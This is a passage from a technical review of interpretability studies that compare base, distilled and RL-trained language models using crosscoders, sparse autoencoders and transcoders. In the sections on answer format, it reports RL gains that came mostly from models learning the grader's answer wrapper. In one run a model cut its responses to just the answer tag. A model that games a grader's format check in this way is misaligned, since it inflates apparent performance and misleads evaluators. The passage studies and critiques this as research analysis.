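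Some of the features most specific to the base model were also active on reasoning text. Baek and Tegmark argue that these features only detect the word "wait", and give three reasons. Steering with them did not make the base model correct itself more. In ablations, reasoning features seemed to have no effect in the base model. The base model also rarely corrects itself and gives "wait" a much lower score than the distilled model does.

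These reasons are weaker than they look. The ablation experiment removed only features with a relative norm above 0.5, so it did not test the base-specific features. A model that rarely writes "wait" may still represent doubt when it reads someone else's doubtful text, and both models were reading such text during the crosscoder's training. The failed steering is also consistent with the distilled model reusing a direction that the base model already had.

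Latent decoupling is another possible explanation, because it would put reasoning features at both ends of the scale. Baek and Tegmark did not look for pairs of features with similar decoder directions or use latent scaling, either of which could have checked for it.

In their L1 crosscoder for Gemma, Minder and colleagues found that the chat-exclusive features most affected by the two known artefacts were also harder to interpret. The self-reflection and verification features have clear example passages, so they are somewhat less likely to be artefacts, though the finding is only a tendency across many features.

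### Sorting features by words

For a closer look, Baek and Tegmark chose four categories of reasoning and defined each by one or two target words:

- **Self-reflection:** "Wait"
- **Deductive reasoning:** "Therefore" and "Thus"
- **Alternative reasoning:** "Alternatively"
- **Contrastive reasoning:** "But" and "However"

They counted how often each feature was active on a category's target words, and assigned a feature to the category if its count was more than 10% of the highest count for any feature. For example, if the most frequent feature was active on 90% of the occurrences of "Wait", any feature active on more than 9% of them counted as a self-reflection feature.

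This rule puts no limit on a feature's activity elsewhere. A feature active at almost every token would fall into all four categories, and a feature for words at the start of a sentence might too. The rule is looser than ReasonScore, which subtracts a feature's activity on other text. Each category included features with relative norms very close to 0 or 1, but because the rule is so loose, this is weak evidence that distillation created features for reasoning.

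In the ablation experiment, Baek and Tegmark selected features that were active on the target words and had relative norms above 0.5, then set the most frequently active of these to zero. They varied how many they removed, from the top 0.5% to the top 20%. They measured the change in the target word's logit, its score before conversion to a probability, averaged over 100 occurrences. In all four categories, the logit dropped significantly in the distilled models and hardly changed in the base models.

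The contrast partly follows from how the features were selected. Removing a feature with a relative norm near 1 changes the distilled model's activation far more than the base model's. But a feature with a relative norm of 0.51 is shared by any reasonable definition, and removing it changes both models by about the same amount. If such features caused much of the difference, the result would suggest that the distilled model reuses old features rather than relying on new ones. Baek and Tegmark did not separate the two cases, or ablate random features or those with relative norms below 0.5 for comparison.

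### Over-thinking and incisive thinking

Baek and Tegmark also steered a distilled model by adding the decoder direction of a single feature. Steering with a self-reflection feature caused what they call over-thinking. When asked for the next number in the sequence 1, 2, 3, the model normally wrote 289 words and answered 6. With steering, it wrote 970 words, invented five answer options, repeatedly arrived at 4, and finally chose option A, which was 4. The steered response was correct, unlike the normal one, but much of the extra text was confusion about the multiple-choice options the model had invented.

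Steering with a deductive feature had the opposite effect, which Baek and Tegmark call incisive thinking. The problem was to find three numbers with a sum of 6, a product of 6, and pairwise products adding up to 11. The model correctly gave 1, 2 and 3 with and without steering, but steering shortened its response from 842 words to 461. According to Baek and Tegmark, the steered model was more confident and went straight to the answer once it had found one root of the cubic equation, while the original tried several methods of polynomial division.

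The two texts start with much the same approach, and the steered one also works through a synthetic division. The most visible difference is style: the steered response has none of the original's "Okay", "Hmm" and "Hey". The feature may therefore produce the tone of a written solution, which is shorter than thinking aloud. One example of each effect is not enough to confirm this, and there are no results for random directions or benchmark accuracy.

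### Scoring features by their effect on "wait"

To find out why a model wrote "wait", one has to look at the token before it, because a feature active on "wait" itself responds to a word the model has already written. Troitskii and colleagues did this for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base, Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a separate crosscoder with 32,768 features at each of layers 7, 15 and 23, which are 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the network. They did not merge the three dictionaries or trace effects from one layer to the next. They steered only at layer 15, and they describe only that layer's crosscoder in the methods of their preprint.

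The texts came from 500 responses by the distilled model to reasoning problems, of which 193 contained "wait". The researchers cut each text just before the word. Let M be the total probability that the reasoning model gives to four spellings of "wait" as the next token. The effect of feature j is the amount by which M falls when its activation z_j becomes zero:

effect_j = M − M(with z_j = 0)

Computing this exactly for every feature would take 32,769 runs of the model per text. Troitskii and colleagues used a linear estimate instead, called attribution. If g is the gradient of M with respect to the residual stream, and d_j is the feature's decoder direction in the reasoning model, then

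score_j = z_j (d_j · g)

Suppose a step of length 1 along d_j raises the probability of "wait" by 0.02, and the feature's activation is 3. The score is 3 × 0.02 = 0.06, so removing the feature is estimated to lower the probability by six percentage points. A single backward pass gives g, which is used to compute the scores for all the features.

The estimate assumes that the slope stays constant down to zero activation, which fails for large effects. Suppose "wait" has a probability of 0.5, and a feature contributes 4 to its logit. The slope is 0.25, so the estimated effect is 1.0. Removing the feature would actually lower the probability from 0.5 to 0.02, an effect of only 0.48. Troitskii and colleagues do not report checking the scores of their selected features against exact ablation.

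The two published versions also define the score differently. The conference version uses the logarithm of the probability and sums the contributions from several tokens, while the preprint uses the probability itself at the last token only. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as much as one from 30% to 60%, so the two definitions could rank features differently, but both versions report the same features and results.

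The researchers averaged each feature's score over many texts and kept the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring features. The top 50 promote "wait", and the passages that activate them most strongly usually contain "wait" and "But". The bottom 50 suppress "wait" and are more varied. For example, feature 1565 is active on the full stop at the end of a stretch of reasoning, and feature 32252 is active on the final answer to a mathematics problem.

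Troitskii and colleagues find this variety striking and conclude that suppressing "wait" is as important for reasoning as promoting it. But probabilities must add up to 1, so a feature can lower the probability of "wait" just by promoting another word. If "wait" has a probability of 40% and "So" has 30%, a feature that doubles the weight of "So" lowers "wait" to about 31%. Features for concluding, restarting or continuing a calculation would therefore all count as suppressors, and they would probably have little in common.

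### One promoter and one suppressor

Troitskii and colleagues steered with all 100 features on a single problem, which asks for three prime numbers that add up to 100. They started just before the first "wait" in the model's response and generated up to 200 tokens. If a is the original activation, the steered activation is

a + α ‖a‖ d / ‖d‖

The added vector is α times as long as the residual stream vector. At α = 1.5, if the feature direction is at right angles to the original activation, the added vector makes up 69% of the squared length of the result. This is very strong steering, and it continues at every new token.

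Without steering, the model wrote "Wait" and checked for a solution without the number 2. It correctly concluded that there is none, because the sum of three odd numbers is odd.

Feature 31748 is one of the promoters. When steering with it at α = 1.25 or 1.5, the text still began with "Wait", but the model then claimed to remember something it had read and moved on to an invented kind of number or a study about the US government. Troitskii and colleagues call this random knowledge recall. Many other promoters only made the model repeat "wait", and steering in the opposite direction made the word disappear. The researchers suspect that these features contribute directly to producing the word, but leave open whether they can trigger any particular kind of reasoning.

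Feature 744 was selected for suppressing the word "Wait". Amplifying it at α = 1.5 removed "Wait" from the start of the text, and the model repeatedly wrote that it should go back to its initial approach or start over. At α = 1.25, the text had the same theme but still began with "Wait". Amplifying a promoter instead produced "Wait" followed by an irrelevant memory. These results are some of the clearest evidence in either study that the word and the backtracking behaviour can occur separately. However, in the published excerpt, the steered model talked about starting over without trying a new approach.

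Two other suppressors had different effects. Feature 188 made the model repeat that it did not know which primes to find. Feature 25929 made it conclude and end its thinking section, while steering in the opposite direction made it stop and look for another solution.

On average across each group, steering towards the suppressors greatly delayed the next "wait", as expected, but steering towards the promoters also delayed it slightly, when it should have made it come sooner. Troitskii and colleagues attribute this slight delay to excessive steering strength. The starting point also matters, because the unsteered text begins with "Wait", so almost any disturbance that changes the first word will delay the next occurrence. Steering with random directions, or with features whose scores are near zero, would show how much of the delay is due to this, but Troitskii and colleagues tested neither.

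### Accuracy and length

The researchers tested four features on 100 MATH500 problems for which the model's original responses contained "wait", 81 of which were correct. They steered at α = 1.5 for only 100 tokens, because steering whole responses degraded the text. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, rated how well each steered text matched the intended behaviour on a scale from 1 to 100.

| Feature amplified | Effect on "wait" | Accuracy | Median length | Match with intended behaviour |
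|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81% | – | – |
| 188 (uncertainty) | suppresses | 84% | +28% | 83 |
| 744 (starting over) | suppresses | 81% | +39% | 58 |
| 25929 (concluding) | suppresses | 79% | +21% | 31 |
| 31748 (recall) | promotes | 61% | +45% | 36 |

The three suppressors had no detectable effect on accuracy, since an accuracy of 81% on 100 problems has a standard error of about 4 points. Amplifying the feature that promotes "wait" lowered accuracy by 20 points, which is too large a drop to be chance. It therefore did not make the model better at catching errors, at least at this strength.

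All four features lengthened the responses, even the one for concluding. The median increase was between 310 and 526 tokens, but only 100 tokens were steered, so the model kept writing more after the steering stopped. It may have been recovering from a garbled passage. Feature 188 fits this explanation, since it matched its label best and lengthened the responses without a measurable change in accuracy. Again, a random direction of the same norm would have been a useful comparison.

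### Shared or exclusive

Troitskii and colleagues list features that promote "wait" and features that suppress it, and both lists contain many features shared by the base and reasoning models. No promoter is exclusive to the base model, and more suppressors than promoters are exclusive to the reasoning model. They infer from this that reasoning fine-tuning devotes a substantial number of features to suppressing "wait" as well as to promoting it.

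They also advise readers to treat the classification with caution, citing Minder and colleagues. The caution is justified because many features that appeared exclusive to one model in L1 crosscoders turned out not to be. Neither Troitskii and colleagues nor Baek and Tegmark report using latent scaling or training a BatchTopK crosscoder on the same activations.

Some of the suppressors are labeled "base-only", which is too strong because they must contribute something to the reasoning model. Troitskii and colleagues suggest that features used only by the base model would make "wait" less likely, because that model never learned to write the word in such contexts. But the score measures an effect on the reasoning model, using that model's decoder direction. A feature that is truly exclusive to the base model has a decoder length of zero there, so its score must also be zero.

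A feature's attribution score for "wait" in the reasoning model does not depend on whether the base model also has the feature. The shared features in both lists are consistent with the reasoning model controlling the word partly through directions it inherited. Computing the same scores in the base model, with its own decoder directions and the same texts, would test this. A shared feature that promoted "wait" only in the reasoning model would suggest reuse, while one that promoted it equally in both models would mean that the change lies elsewhere, perhaps in when the feature is active.

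### Differences besides reasoning

Even a crosscoder without artefacts would not show what caused a difference between the models, because distillation changes many things at once, including the response format, the length of the texts and the range of tasks. An exclusive feature could come from any of these. For instance, the verification feature that is active on test cases might reflect either additional training on programming problems or a new habit of checking.

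The training method also complicates interpretation, because distillation alone would be expected to produce a feature for "wait". The Sequence (2026), a newsletter on AI, describes R1's traces as full of false starts and self-corrections. To imitate them well, a model must predict where R1 would write "wait", whether or not the word helps it solve the problem. Hesitation features might have a different role after RL, but neither study includes a model trained with RL.

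Both studies also compare only the start and end of training, so they cannot show whether a feature appeared before, during or after the improvement in accuracy. Separating these explanations requires training several models from the same base on the same problems, while varying the solutions, lengths or training methods.

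## Controlled training from the same base model

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained their own models instead of comparing released ones. They fine-tuned each of two base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, once by distillation and once by RL, using the same 47,000 mathematics problems.

For distillation, Qwen3-32B, a larger model, wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept only those with correct final answers. For RL, the model made eight attempts at each problem and a program checked the final answers. Each run went through the problems once. The table shows accuracy in percent on MATH500 and on five multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics.

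| Model | MATH500 | CommonsenseQA | SciQ | OpenBookQA | HeadQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 26.0 | 20.1 | 78.5 | 23.6 | 31.7 | 36.0 |
| – distilled | 68.4 | 19.6 | 51.8 | 25.8 | 31.2 | 34.4 |
| – RL | 77.0 | 50.5 | 89.5 | 27.2 | 32.7 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0 | 77.6 | 86.9 | 28.4 | 33.7 | 41.9 |
| – distilled | 69.2 | 30.1 | 79.4 | 26.4 | 31.2 | 37.0 |
| – RL | 71.4 | 76.1 | 90.7 | 32.8 | 36.1 | 42.5 |

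Distillation sharply lowered some scores, including a 47.5-point drop on CommonsenseQA for Qwen2.5-7B. RL caused no such drops, and Shi and colleagues set out to explain why training on mathematics helped with other subjects. But most of the improvement came from two results for Qwen3-4B-Base, which gained 30.4 points on CommonsenseQA and 11.0 on SciQ. The other eight changes after RL ranged from −1.5 to +4.4 points. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so the base model's score of 20.1% is about what guessing would give. The model may have failed to handle the question format rather than lacked the knowledge.

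### Exclusive features after distillation and after RL

Shi and colleagues first trained a separate crosscoder for each pair of base and fine-tuned model, on the residual stream of the middle layer. Most features had a relative decoder norm near 0.5. After distillation, many features had values above 0.8, some of them close to 1, while others were close to 0. After RL, very few features were near 0 or 1.

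Each of these crosscoders has its own dictionary, so they cannot show whether the distilled model and the RL model gained the same feature. The researchers therefore trained a three-model crosscoder, which works like the two-model version but gives each feature three decoder directions, one each for the base, distilled and RL models. Their Model Attribution Score (MAS) is one model's share of the total decoder length. For the RL model,

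MAS_RL = ‖d_RL‖₁ / (‖d_base‖₁ + ‖d_distilled‖₁ + ‖d_RL‖₁)

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The three scores add up to 1, and a feature that all three models share equally scores 0.33 in each. Suppose a feature has lengths of 0.2 in the base model, 1.0 in the distilled model and 0.8 in the RL model. Its scores are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, so it belongs mainly to the two fine-tuned models. Two separate crosscoders might each have found this feature, with a relative norm of 0.8 or more, but nobody could have read off that it was the same one.

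Many features had a high MAS for the distilled model, but far fewer did for the RL model. The two-model comparison gave the same pattern for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is already instruction-tuned. Shi and colleagues describe each model's scores separately and do not count the features that both fine-tuned models have and the base model lacks, although a joint dictionary is especially suited to finding them.

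Evidence from work that doesn't use sparse dictionaries also supports the claim that RL changes the model less than distillation. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports that RL on Qwen2.5-32B changed the next-token probabilities at only a few tokens, while supervised fine-tuning changed them more broadly.

The reason for the difference is less clear. Shi and colleagues attribute it to the training signal, since distillation prescribes every token of the solution and RL only rewards the final answer. But the learning rate, which largely determines how far each update moves the weights, was also fifty times higher for distillation (5 × 10⁻⁵) than for RL (1 × 10⁻⁶). The distilled model also had to imitate another model's style. Supervised training on the base model's own correct solutions, at a lower learning rate, would help to separate these causes.

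It is also uncertain how many of the distilled model's exclusive features are new. The crosscoders use the L1 penalty, which can make shared features look exclusive, and distillation changed the model more than RL did, so this artefact could affect more of its features. Shi and colleagues report neither latent scaling nor a BatchTopK crosscoder. Half of the crosscoders' training text consisted of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, which probably resemble the distilled model's training data more than they resemble the RL model's output. A feature that RL strengthened only in the RL model's own style of answer could therefore be rare in that text.

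### Feature turnover during training

To see when the features appeared, Shi and colleagues saved five checkpoints of each model during training and trained a separate crosscoder on each checkpoint paired with the base model. For each checkpoint, they listed the 50 features with the highest relative norms. In the distilled models, many features stayed on the list from the first checkpoint to the last. In the RL models, neighbouring checkpoints shared almost none of their top 50 features until late in training. The researchers conclude that distillation fixes its features early, while RL keeps reorganising them.

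The RL result could be largely noise. If few features have a relative norm far from 0.5 after RL, many of the top 50 will have nearly equal relative norms, and small changes can reorder them. The distilled model's top features are well separated from the rest, so their ranking is more stable. One would therefore expect a similar contrast between the two models even if RL had strengthened the same few features throughout training.

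The lists also come from different dictionaries, and Shi and colleagues do not explain how they matched features between checkpoints. Starting every crosscoder from the same random weights might keep the feature numbering roughly stable when the models barely differ, but this would need checking. Training two crosscoders on the same checkpoint would show how much the lists differ even when the model has not changed.

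### Features from questions that RL fixed

Shi and colleagues selected features using questions that the base model answered wrongly and the RL model answered correctly, rather than by looking for words such as "wait". They call these questions generalization-critical samples. For each one, they recorded both models' activations at the last token and encoded the two separately. A feature's score is its activation in the RL model minus its activation in the base model, averaged over the critical samples of one benchmark. They kept only the features that scored at least 20% of the highest score on each of the five benchmarks, which left 50 features for Qwen3-4B-Base and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B.

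Shi and colleagues' main evidence for features that help the model generalize regardless of the task is the large overlap between benchmarks, over 80% in some cases. However, a crosscoder's encoder has separate weights for each model, and training does little to keep them balanced when the models' activations are almost identical. Suppose the two models have exactly the same activation, but a feature's encoder weights turn it into 3 for the RL model and 1 for the base model. The feature then scores 2 on every question in every benchmark, although nothing differs between the models. Computing the same scores on questions that both models answer correctly would reveal such features, but Shi and colleagues do not report doing this.

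They then set the selected features to zero in the RL model and to a fixed activation of 3.0 in the base model. They measured both effects only on critical samples, including samples from LogiQA and PIQA, two benchmarks they had not used to select features. The table gives the share of critical samples that the RL model lost and the share that the base model gained. The last column shows the accuracy of random guessing.

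| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B, lost | Qwen3-4B, gained | Qwen2.5-7B, lost | Qwen2.5-7B, gained | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 46.2% | 36.3% | 21.9% | 12.5% | 25% |
| CommonsenseQA | 43.9% | 36.0% | 24.4% | 24.4% | 20% |
| HeadQA | 21.2% | 21.2% | 23.8% | 14.3% | 20–25% |
| SciQ | 14.0% | 38.0% | 44.4% | 55.6% | 25% |
| ARC-Challenge | 33.3% | 33.3% | 20.0% | 40.0% | 25% |
| LogiQA | 24.5% | 23.3% | 24.0% | 24.0% | 25% |
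| PIQA | 17.6% | 28.2% | 11.8% | 32.9% | 50% |

These percentages are less impressive than they look because, by definition, the RL model starts with all of the critical samples correct and the base model with none. Any disturbance that changes some answers can only lower the RL model's accuracy and raise the base model's. If an intervention made the base model guess at random, it would appear to gain 25% on a four-option benchmark. The gains on SciQ and ARC-Challenge are higher than that, but all four gains on the two held-out benchmarks are below the level of guessing.

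The critical samples also exclude every question that the base model answered correctly, so the results do not show whether amplification made as many answers wrong as it corrected. Shi and colleagues report neither the overall accuracy after the intervention nor the number of critical samples, which may be small. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's 4.4-point gain on OpenBookQA is a net increase of 22 correct answers out of 500. Shi and colleagues also did not test random features at the same strength. The interventions therefore show that the selected features can change answers, but not that amplifying them improves the base model or that other features would have less effect.

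### One dictionary for every checkpoint

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, avoided having to match features between checkpoints. Their method, Fixed-SAE Track, trains a single SAE on activations from the starting model and all the RL checkpoints. The SAE then stays fixed, so a feature number always refers to the same direction. Unlike a crosscoder, this SAE gives each feature a separate activation for each model, so the method can show that a feature has become more active without counting it as a new one.

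Most of the experiments start from the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The researchers trained it on mathematics problems with RL for 600 steps and saved it every 50 steps, which gives 13 versions including the original. The main SAE takes activations from layer 27, close to the output, and has 12,288 features, 32 of which are active at a time.

If ā_f(t) is the average activation of feature f over many prompts at training step t, the feature's drift is

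Δ_f = ā_f(T) − ā_f(0)

where T is the last step. A feature whose average activation rises from 0.10 to 0.57 has a drift of +0.47. Du and colleagues measured drift at the last token of the prompt. All the versions have read identical text at that point, so the comparison is fair, but none of them has begun to reason. The SAE apparently learned from activations at that same position, so it may be a poorer description of the text that the models generate afterwards.

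Only about ten features changed substantially. The largest drift grew with depth, from 0.013 at layers 6 and 13 to 0.017 at layer 20, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27. Du and colleagues conclude that RL makes a small edit near the output and leaves the rest of the model mostly alone. The size of the edit is uncertain, because they report in another table that feature 4974 drifted by +0.47 in one run and +0.81 in another, many times the 0.060 maximum. They also call the change gradual, but about 86% of the total amplification occurred in the first 50 steps.

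The researchers labeled each feature by looking at the generated tokens on which it was most active. RL amplified features for arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas in LaTeX (a typesetting language), paragraph breaks and the start of new reasoning steps. It suppressed features for the people, objects and units in a problem, and for connecting text between steps. When the researchers instead selected features whose activation rose with the reward, they again found mostly features for paragraph breaks, new lines and section markers. In models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, the most amplified features were similar.

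Du and colleagues describe the amplified features as formatting. That label fits features that activate on LaTeX edges and new lines better than those that activate on arithmetic operators or new steps. A model that writes out more of its calculation will produce more plus signs and steps, and the extra calculation may help it reach the answer. Knowing which tokens activate such a feature is not enough to tell whether it changes the layout or the calculation.

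The labels are also more stable than the features behind them. Four RL algorithms produced drifts with an average rank correlation of 0.42. Two of them, GRPO (the method with group-based advantages that DeepSeek used) and the simpler REINFORCE, suppressed fairly similar sets of features, with an overlap of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the overlap for amplified features was only 0.28.

### Correct answers and readable answers

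The reward in this experiment required a correct number inside an answer tag or a box. A model can therefore earn more reward by solving more problems or by putting answers it already finds where the grader looks for them. Du and colleagues separated the two with three scores:

- **Strict accuracy** counts an answer only if it is correct and in the required wrapper.
- **Lenient accuracy** counts a correct answer in any form, taking the last number if there is no wrapper.
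- **Tag rate** is the share of responses that contain the wrapper, whether or not the answer is correct.

Strict accuracy is roughly the product of the other two. The researchers then steered the starting model by adding the amplified features' decoder directions, multiplied by a strength α, at layer 27.

| Condition | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Tag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
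| Steered, α = 5 | 0.075 | 0.250 | 0.317 |
| Steered, α = 10 | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| Steered, α = 15 | 0.117 | 0.200 | 0.467 |
| Steered, α = 20 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.033 |
| After RL | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

RL multiplied the tag rate by 5.8 but lenient accuracy by only 1.1, so almost all of the gain in strict accuracy came from adding the tag. In one example, the starting model worked out the correct answer, 7, but left off the tag. The RL model did essentially the same arithmetic and included the tag.

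Steering at α = 10 had a similar effect, and steering in random directions did not produce the same peak. The reported confidence intervals imply about 120 test problems, so strict accuracy rose from 6 correct answers to 23, compared with 21 after RL. The change in lenient accuracy, from 33 correct answers to 40, could easily be due to chance.

The paper's abstract states that steering recovers "around 80%" of RL's performance gain, but none of the reported results match that figure. At α = 10, steering raised strict accuracy by 0.142 and RL raised it by 0.125, so steering recovered about 114% of the gain. It recovered 20% at α = 5 and 54% at α = 15. Steering mainly recovered the use of the wrapper, whereas the 80% figure suggests that it recovered most of an improvement in mathematical ability.

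The pattern also held in other runs. After RL on GSM8K, strict accuracy on GSM8K rose by 0.23 and lenient accuracy by 0.05. On MATH-500, which this model had not trained on, strict accuracy rose by 0.13 and lenient accuracy by 0.03.

Worked examples in the prompt gave the starting model nearly all of RL's accuracy gain on GSM8K, but only about a third of it on MATH-500, the harder benchmark. On GSM8K, the examples raised accuracy from 0.396 to 0.748, compared with 0.760 for the RL model without examples. On MATH-500, they raised it from 0.360 to 0.452, while RL reached 0.614. Examples can demonstrate both a format and a way of solving problems, so this comparison does not show how much of RL's gain came from formatting.

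Longer training produced a clearer improvement. The original run had levelled off because its learning rate was falling towards zero. Du and colleagues continued from that point for 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate. Lenient accuracy rose from 0.300 in the starting model to 0.408, strict accuracy from 0.050 to 0.408, and the tag rate from 0.108 to 0.983. They interpret the rise in lenient accuracy as a modest gain in reasoning. If this test also used 120 problems, the model solved 49 instead of 36, a difference of slightly less than two standard errors.

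After RL, a model can solve more problems on the first attempt by using solutions that the base model could already produce. Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered wrongly when it always chose the most probable token, but answered correctly after RL. When they sampled 64 responses per problem from the base model, it solved all 29 at least once. It was correct in 23.5% of single attempts, so these were not lucky guesses. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also reported that base models catch up with RL-trained models when given many attempts. However, GSM8K is easy, and these 29 problems cannot show what would happen on problems that the base model almost never solves.

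### Arithmetic features and new features

Some features did affect whether the arithmetic was right. Du and colleagues identified a small group of features, R, that met four conditions, including being active in the starting model's rare correct answers, distinguishing hard problems from trivial ones, and becoming more active through RL. Ablating R in the RL model lowered lenient accuracy from 0.358 to 0.242 on GSM8K and from 0.208 to 0.117 on MATH-500. The model still wrote in orderly steps but got numbers wrong. Ablating a group of formatting features changed accuracy by at most 0.008, and ablating random groups of the same size had almost no effect. Accuracy on general knowledge and logic questions hardly changed either.

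These controls provide stronger evidence that R has a specific role than most studies of this kind provide for their features, but the size of the effect is unsettled. Elsewhere in the same paper, ablating R lowers GSM8K accuracy by 0.30 to 0.37, which would have reduced an accuracy of 0.358 to almost zero. The ablation results in the larger models were inconclusive.

None of the features the paper names as members of R is among the most amplified, so a study that listed only the features with the largest drift could find the formatting features but miss the arithmetic ones.

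Adding R to the starting model did not give it the RL model's ability. The best version, which held the features at a chosen activation, raised accuracy by 0.06, compared with about 0.34 from RL. Du and colleagues observed that R stays active while the RL model works through a problem but fades in the starting model. This suggests that RL changes how long existing features stay active. Adding a constant amount of R may fail because it does not adjust to each step of the calculation and, for instance, acts at tokens where there is nothing to compute.

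R's presence in the starting model also does not rule out new features elsewhere. Du and colleagues announce a synthetic benchmark, with the relevant features known in advance, to test whether RL can create a feature, but they report no results from it. Their SAE was trained on the RL checkpoints as well as the original model, so it could in principle detect a new feature in the real models as one that is inactive at step 0 and active later. But the SAE leaves about 52% of the variance in the activations unexplained, so it could miss a new feature.

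Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEPO*, offer indirect evidence that a base model's features remain useful during RL. They trained an SAE only on the base model, froze it, and used its features to compare tokens from correct and incorrect solutions. Tokens that resembled those in correct solutions received more credit. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this method raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 35.6% to 38.7%. If RL had quickly changed what the features represent, they would probably have been a poor guide for assigning credit. The result provides little evidence about new features, which an SAE trained only on the base model cannot represent.

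### Generalization or answer format

Shi and colleagues found features that seemed to carry an ability from mathematics to other subjects, while Du and colleagues found mostly formatting features. The results may differ partly because the two groups studied different layers. Shi and colleagues studied the middle layer, where Du and colleagues found little drift. Du and colleagues studied a layer near the output, where one would expect features for the next token to dominate.

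The features in the two studies could also be more alike than their labels suggest. The 50 features from Qwen3-4B-Base were all more active in the RL model at the end of questions from five benchmarks. All five benchmarks are multiple-choice, so a feature for choosing one of the listed options would pass this selection. It would also help on LogiQA and PIQA, which are also multiple-choice. Shi and colleagues argue that their features do not depend on particular words or tasks, but they do not report what text activates these features.

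They also do not report checking whether the models' answers were extracted correctly. They used the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a public program that by default scores these benchmarks by comparing the probabilities of the listed options, without having the model write anything. If they kept the default, no answer could have been missed, but the models would not have written any reasoning either. The jump from 20.1% to 50.5% on CommonsenseQA could then mean that the model learned through RL to connect its answer with the right option letter.

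When models do write out their answers, the choice of grader can produce much of an apparent gain. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) scored the same responses twice, first with answer-reading programs from public code and then with one that accepts a stated answer either in a box or in ordinary text. Lyu calls the part of the gain that disappears with the second program the format gain. On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, Qwen2.5-7B gained 30.6 points from RL when scored by a program that reads only boxes and 9.8 points when scored by the more permissive program, a format gain of 20.8 points.

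Across four pairs of released 7B models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, answer format accounted for 82% of the gain, or 77% when language models independently read the responses. The base models usually stated their answers in text, while the RL models more often used a box. For a 32B model that another team trained with a different method, the share was only about 2%, because the base model already used the box when asked. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, Lyu also found almost no format gain with programs that read only boxes, since the base models already boxed nearly all of their answers.

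The large format effect that Du and colleagues found is therefore not a general property of RL on mathematics. Their starting model used the required wrapper in only 9% of its responses, so it had much to gain from learning the format. *Learning on the Job* (2025) also separates well-formed from correct answers, for the larger Qwen3-8B, and reports a substantial improvement in correctness. How much of a gain comes from format depends on how often the starting model already answers in the expected form, a rate that feature studies rarely report.

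Testing the 50 features on open-ended versions of the same questions would show whether they help with more than choosing an option. The test would also need to include accuracy on all the questions, not only the critical samples, and a comparison with random features at the same strength.

Both studies used small models and short runs. Shi and colleagues trained for about 370 batches of problems, and the main run by Du and colleagues lasted 600 steps. In another of Du and colleagues' runs, the average response shrank from 205 tokens early on to 9 later, because the model learned to write only the answer tag. DeepSeek-R1-Zero hardly used the word "wait" in its first 4,000 steps. By contrast, the RL model in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response on AIME problems, versus 0.3 for its base model. Neither feature study reports how often its RL models hesitate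 or backtrack, so their results may not apply to models that have learned to revise their work over thousands of tokens.

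## Modelling the change in computation directly

If the activations of two models differ after layer 15, an SAE or a crosscoder can show the differences but not which layer produced them, because the residual stream carries forward what earlier layers added. A transcoder avoids this problem by describing what a single MLP computes.

Modelling the computation may also give better features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares a transcoder with an SAE on a test network whose features are known. The transcoder's learned directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the vectors that the true features write, against 0.47 for the SAE's decoder directions. An SAE's input is also its target, so it can reconstruct that target using directions that don't match the true features, whereas a transcoder has to reproduce what the MLP does. A similarity of 0.71 is well short of a match, and results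 from a test network may not carry over to language models.

Hu, Ward and colleagues used transcoder adapters, which learn only the difference between the MLPs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and those of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The learned features therefore don't have to cover what the base model already did.

### A frozen MLP plus a sparse correction

The method builds a third network, the replacement model, from parts of the other two. Attention, the embeddings and everything else outside the MLPs come from the reasoning model. The MLPs come from the base model and stay frozen. Beside each MLP runs a transcoder T, which reads the same input x and has the same form as an SAE:

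T(x) = D ReLU(Ex + b) + c

If ĥ is the vector that enters a layer of the replacement model, the layer computes

ĥ′ = ĥ + Attention_reasoning(ĥ)

ĥ″ = ĥ′ + MLP_base(ĥ′) + T(ĥ′)

Training changes only the transcoders, so that MLP_base(x) + T(x) comes close to MLP_reasoning(x).

Suppose the base model's MLP outputs (0.5, −0.2) at some token and the reasoning model's MLP outputs (0.9, −0.2). The adapter has to supply the difference, (0.4, 0), which one feature with activation 2 and decoder direction (0.2, 0) can provide. Where the two MLPs give the same output, no feature needs to be active.

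Very few features need to be active on each token to model the difference. Hu and colleagues trained five adapters with an L0 between 0.1 and 10, far below the usual 20 to 200. Each adapter has 8,192 features at each of the 28 layers, or about 229,000 in total. L0 here is the average number of active features per token at each layer, so an L0 of 1.4 means about 39 active features per token across the whole network, and an L0 of 0.1 means about three.

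These counts leave out the offset c, a fixed vector that each layer's adapter adds at every token. According to the survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues, Sinii and others used trained steering vectors, which are also fixed additions, to guide base models to reason. Part of the sparsest adapter's success could therefore come from its offsets instead of its features. Testing an adapter with only offsets would have settled this, but Hu, Ward and colleagues do not report one.

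### What each loss is for

The first loss compares outputs. It is the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the reasoning model, y, and those of the replacement model. On its own, this loss would accept any internal route to the right prediction. The second loss therefore compares the two residual streams at every layer:

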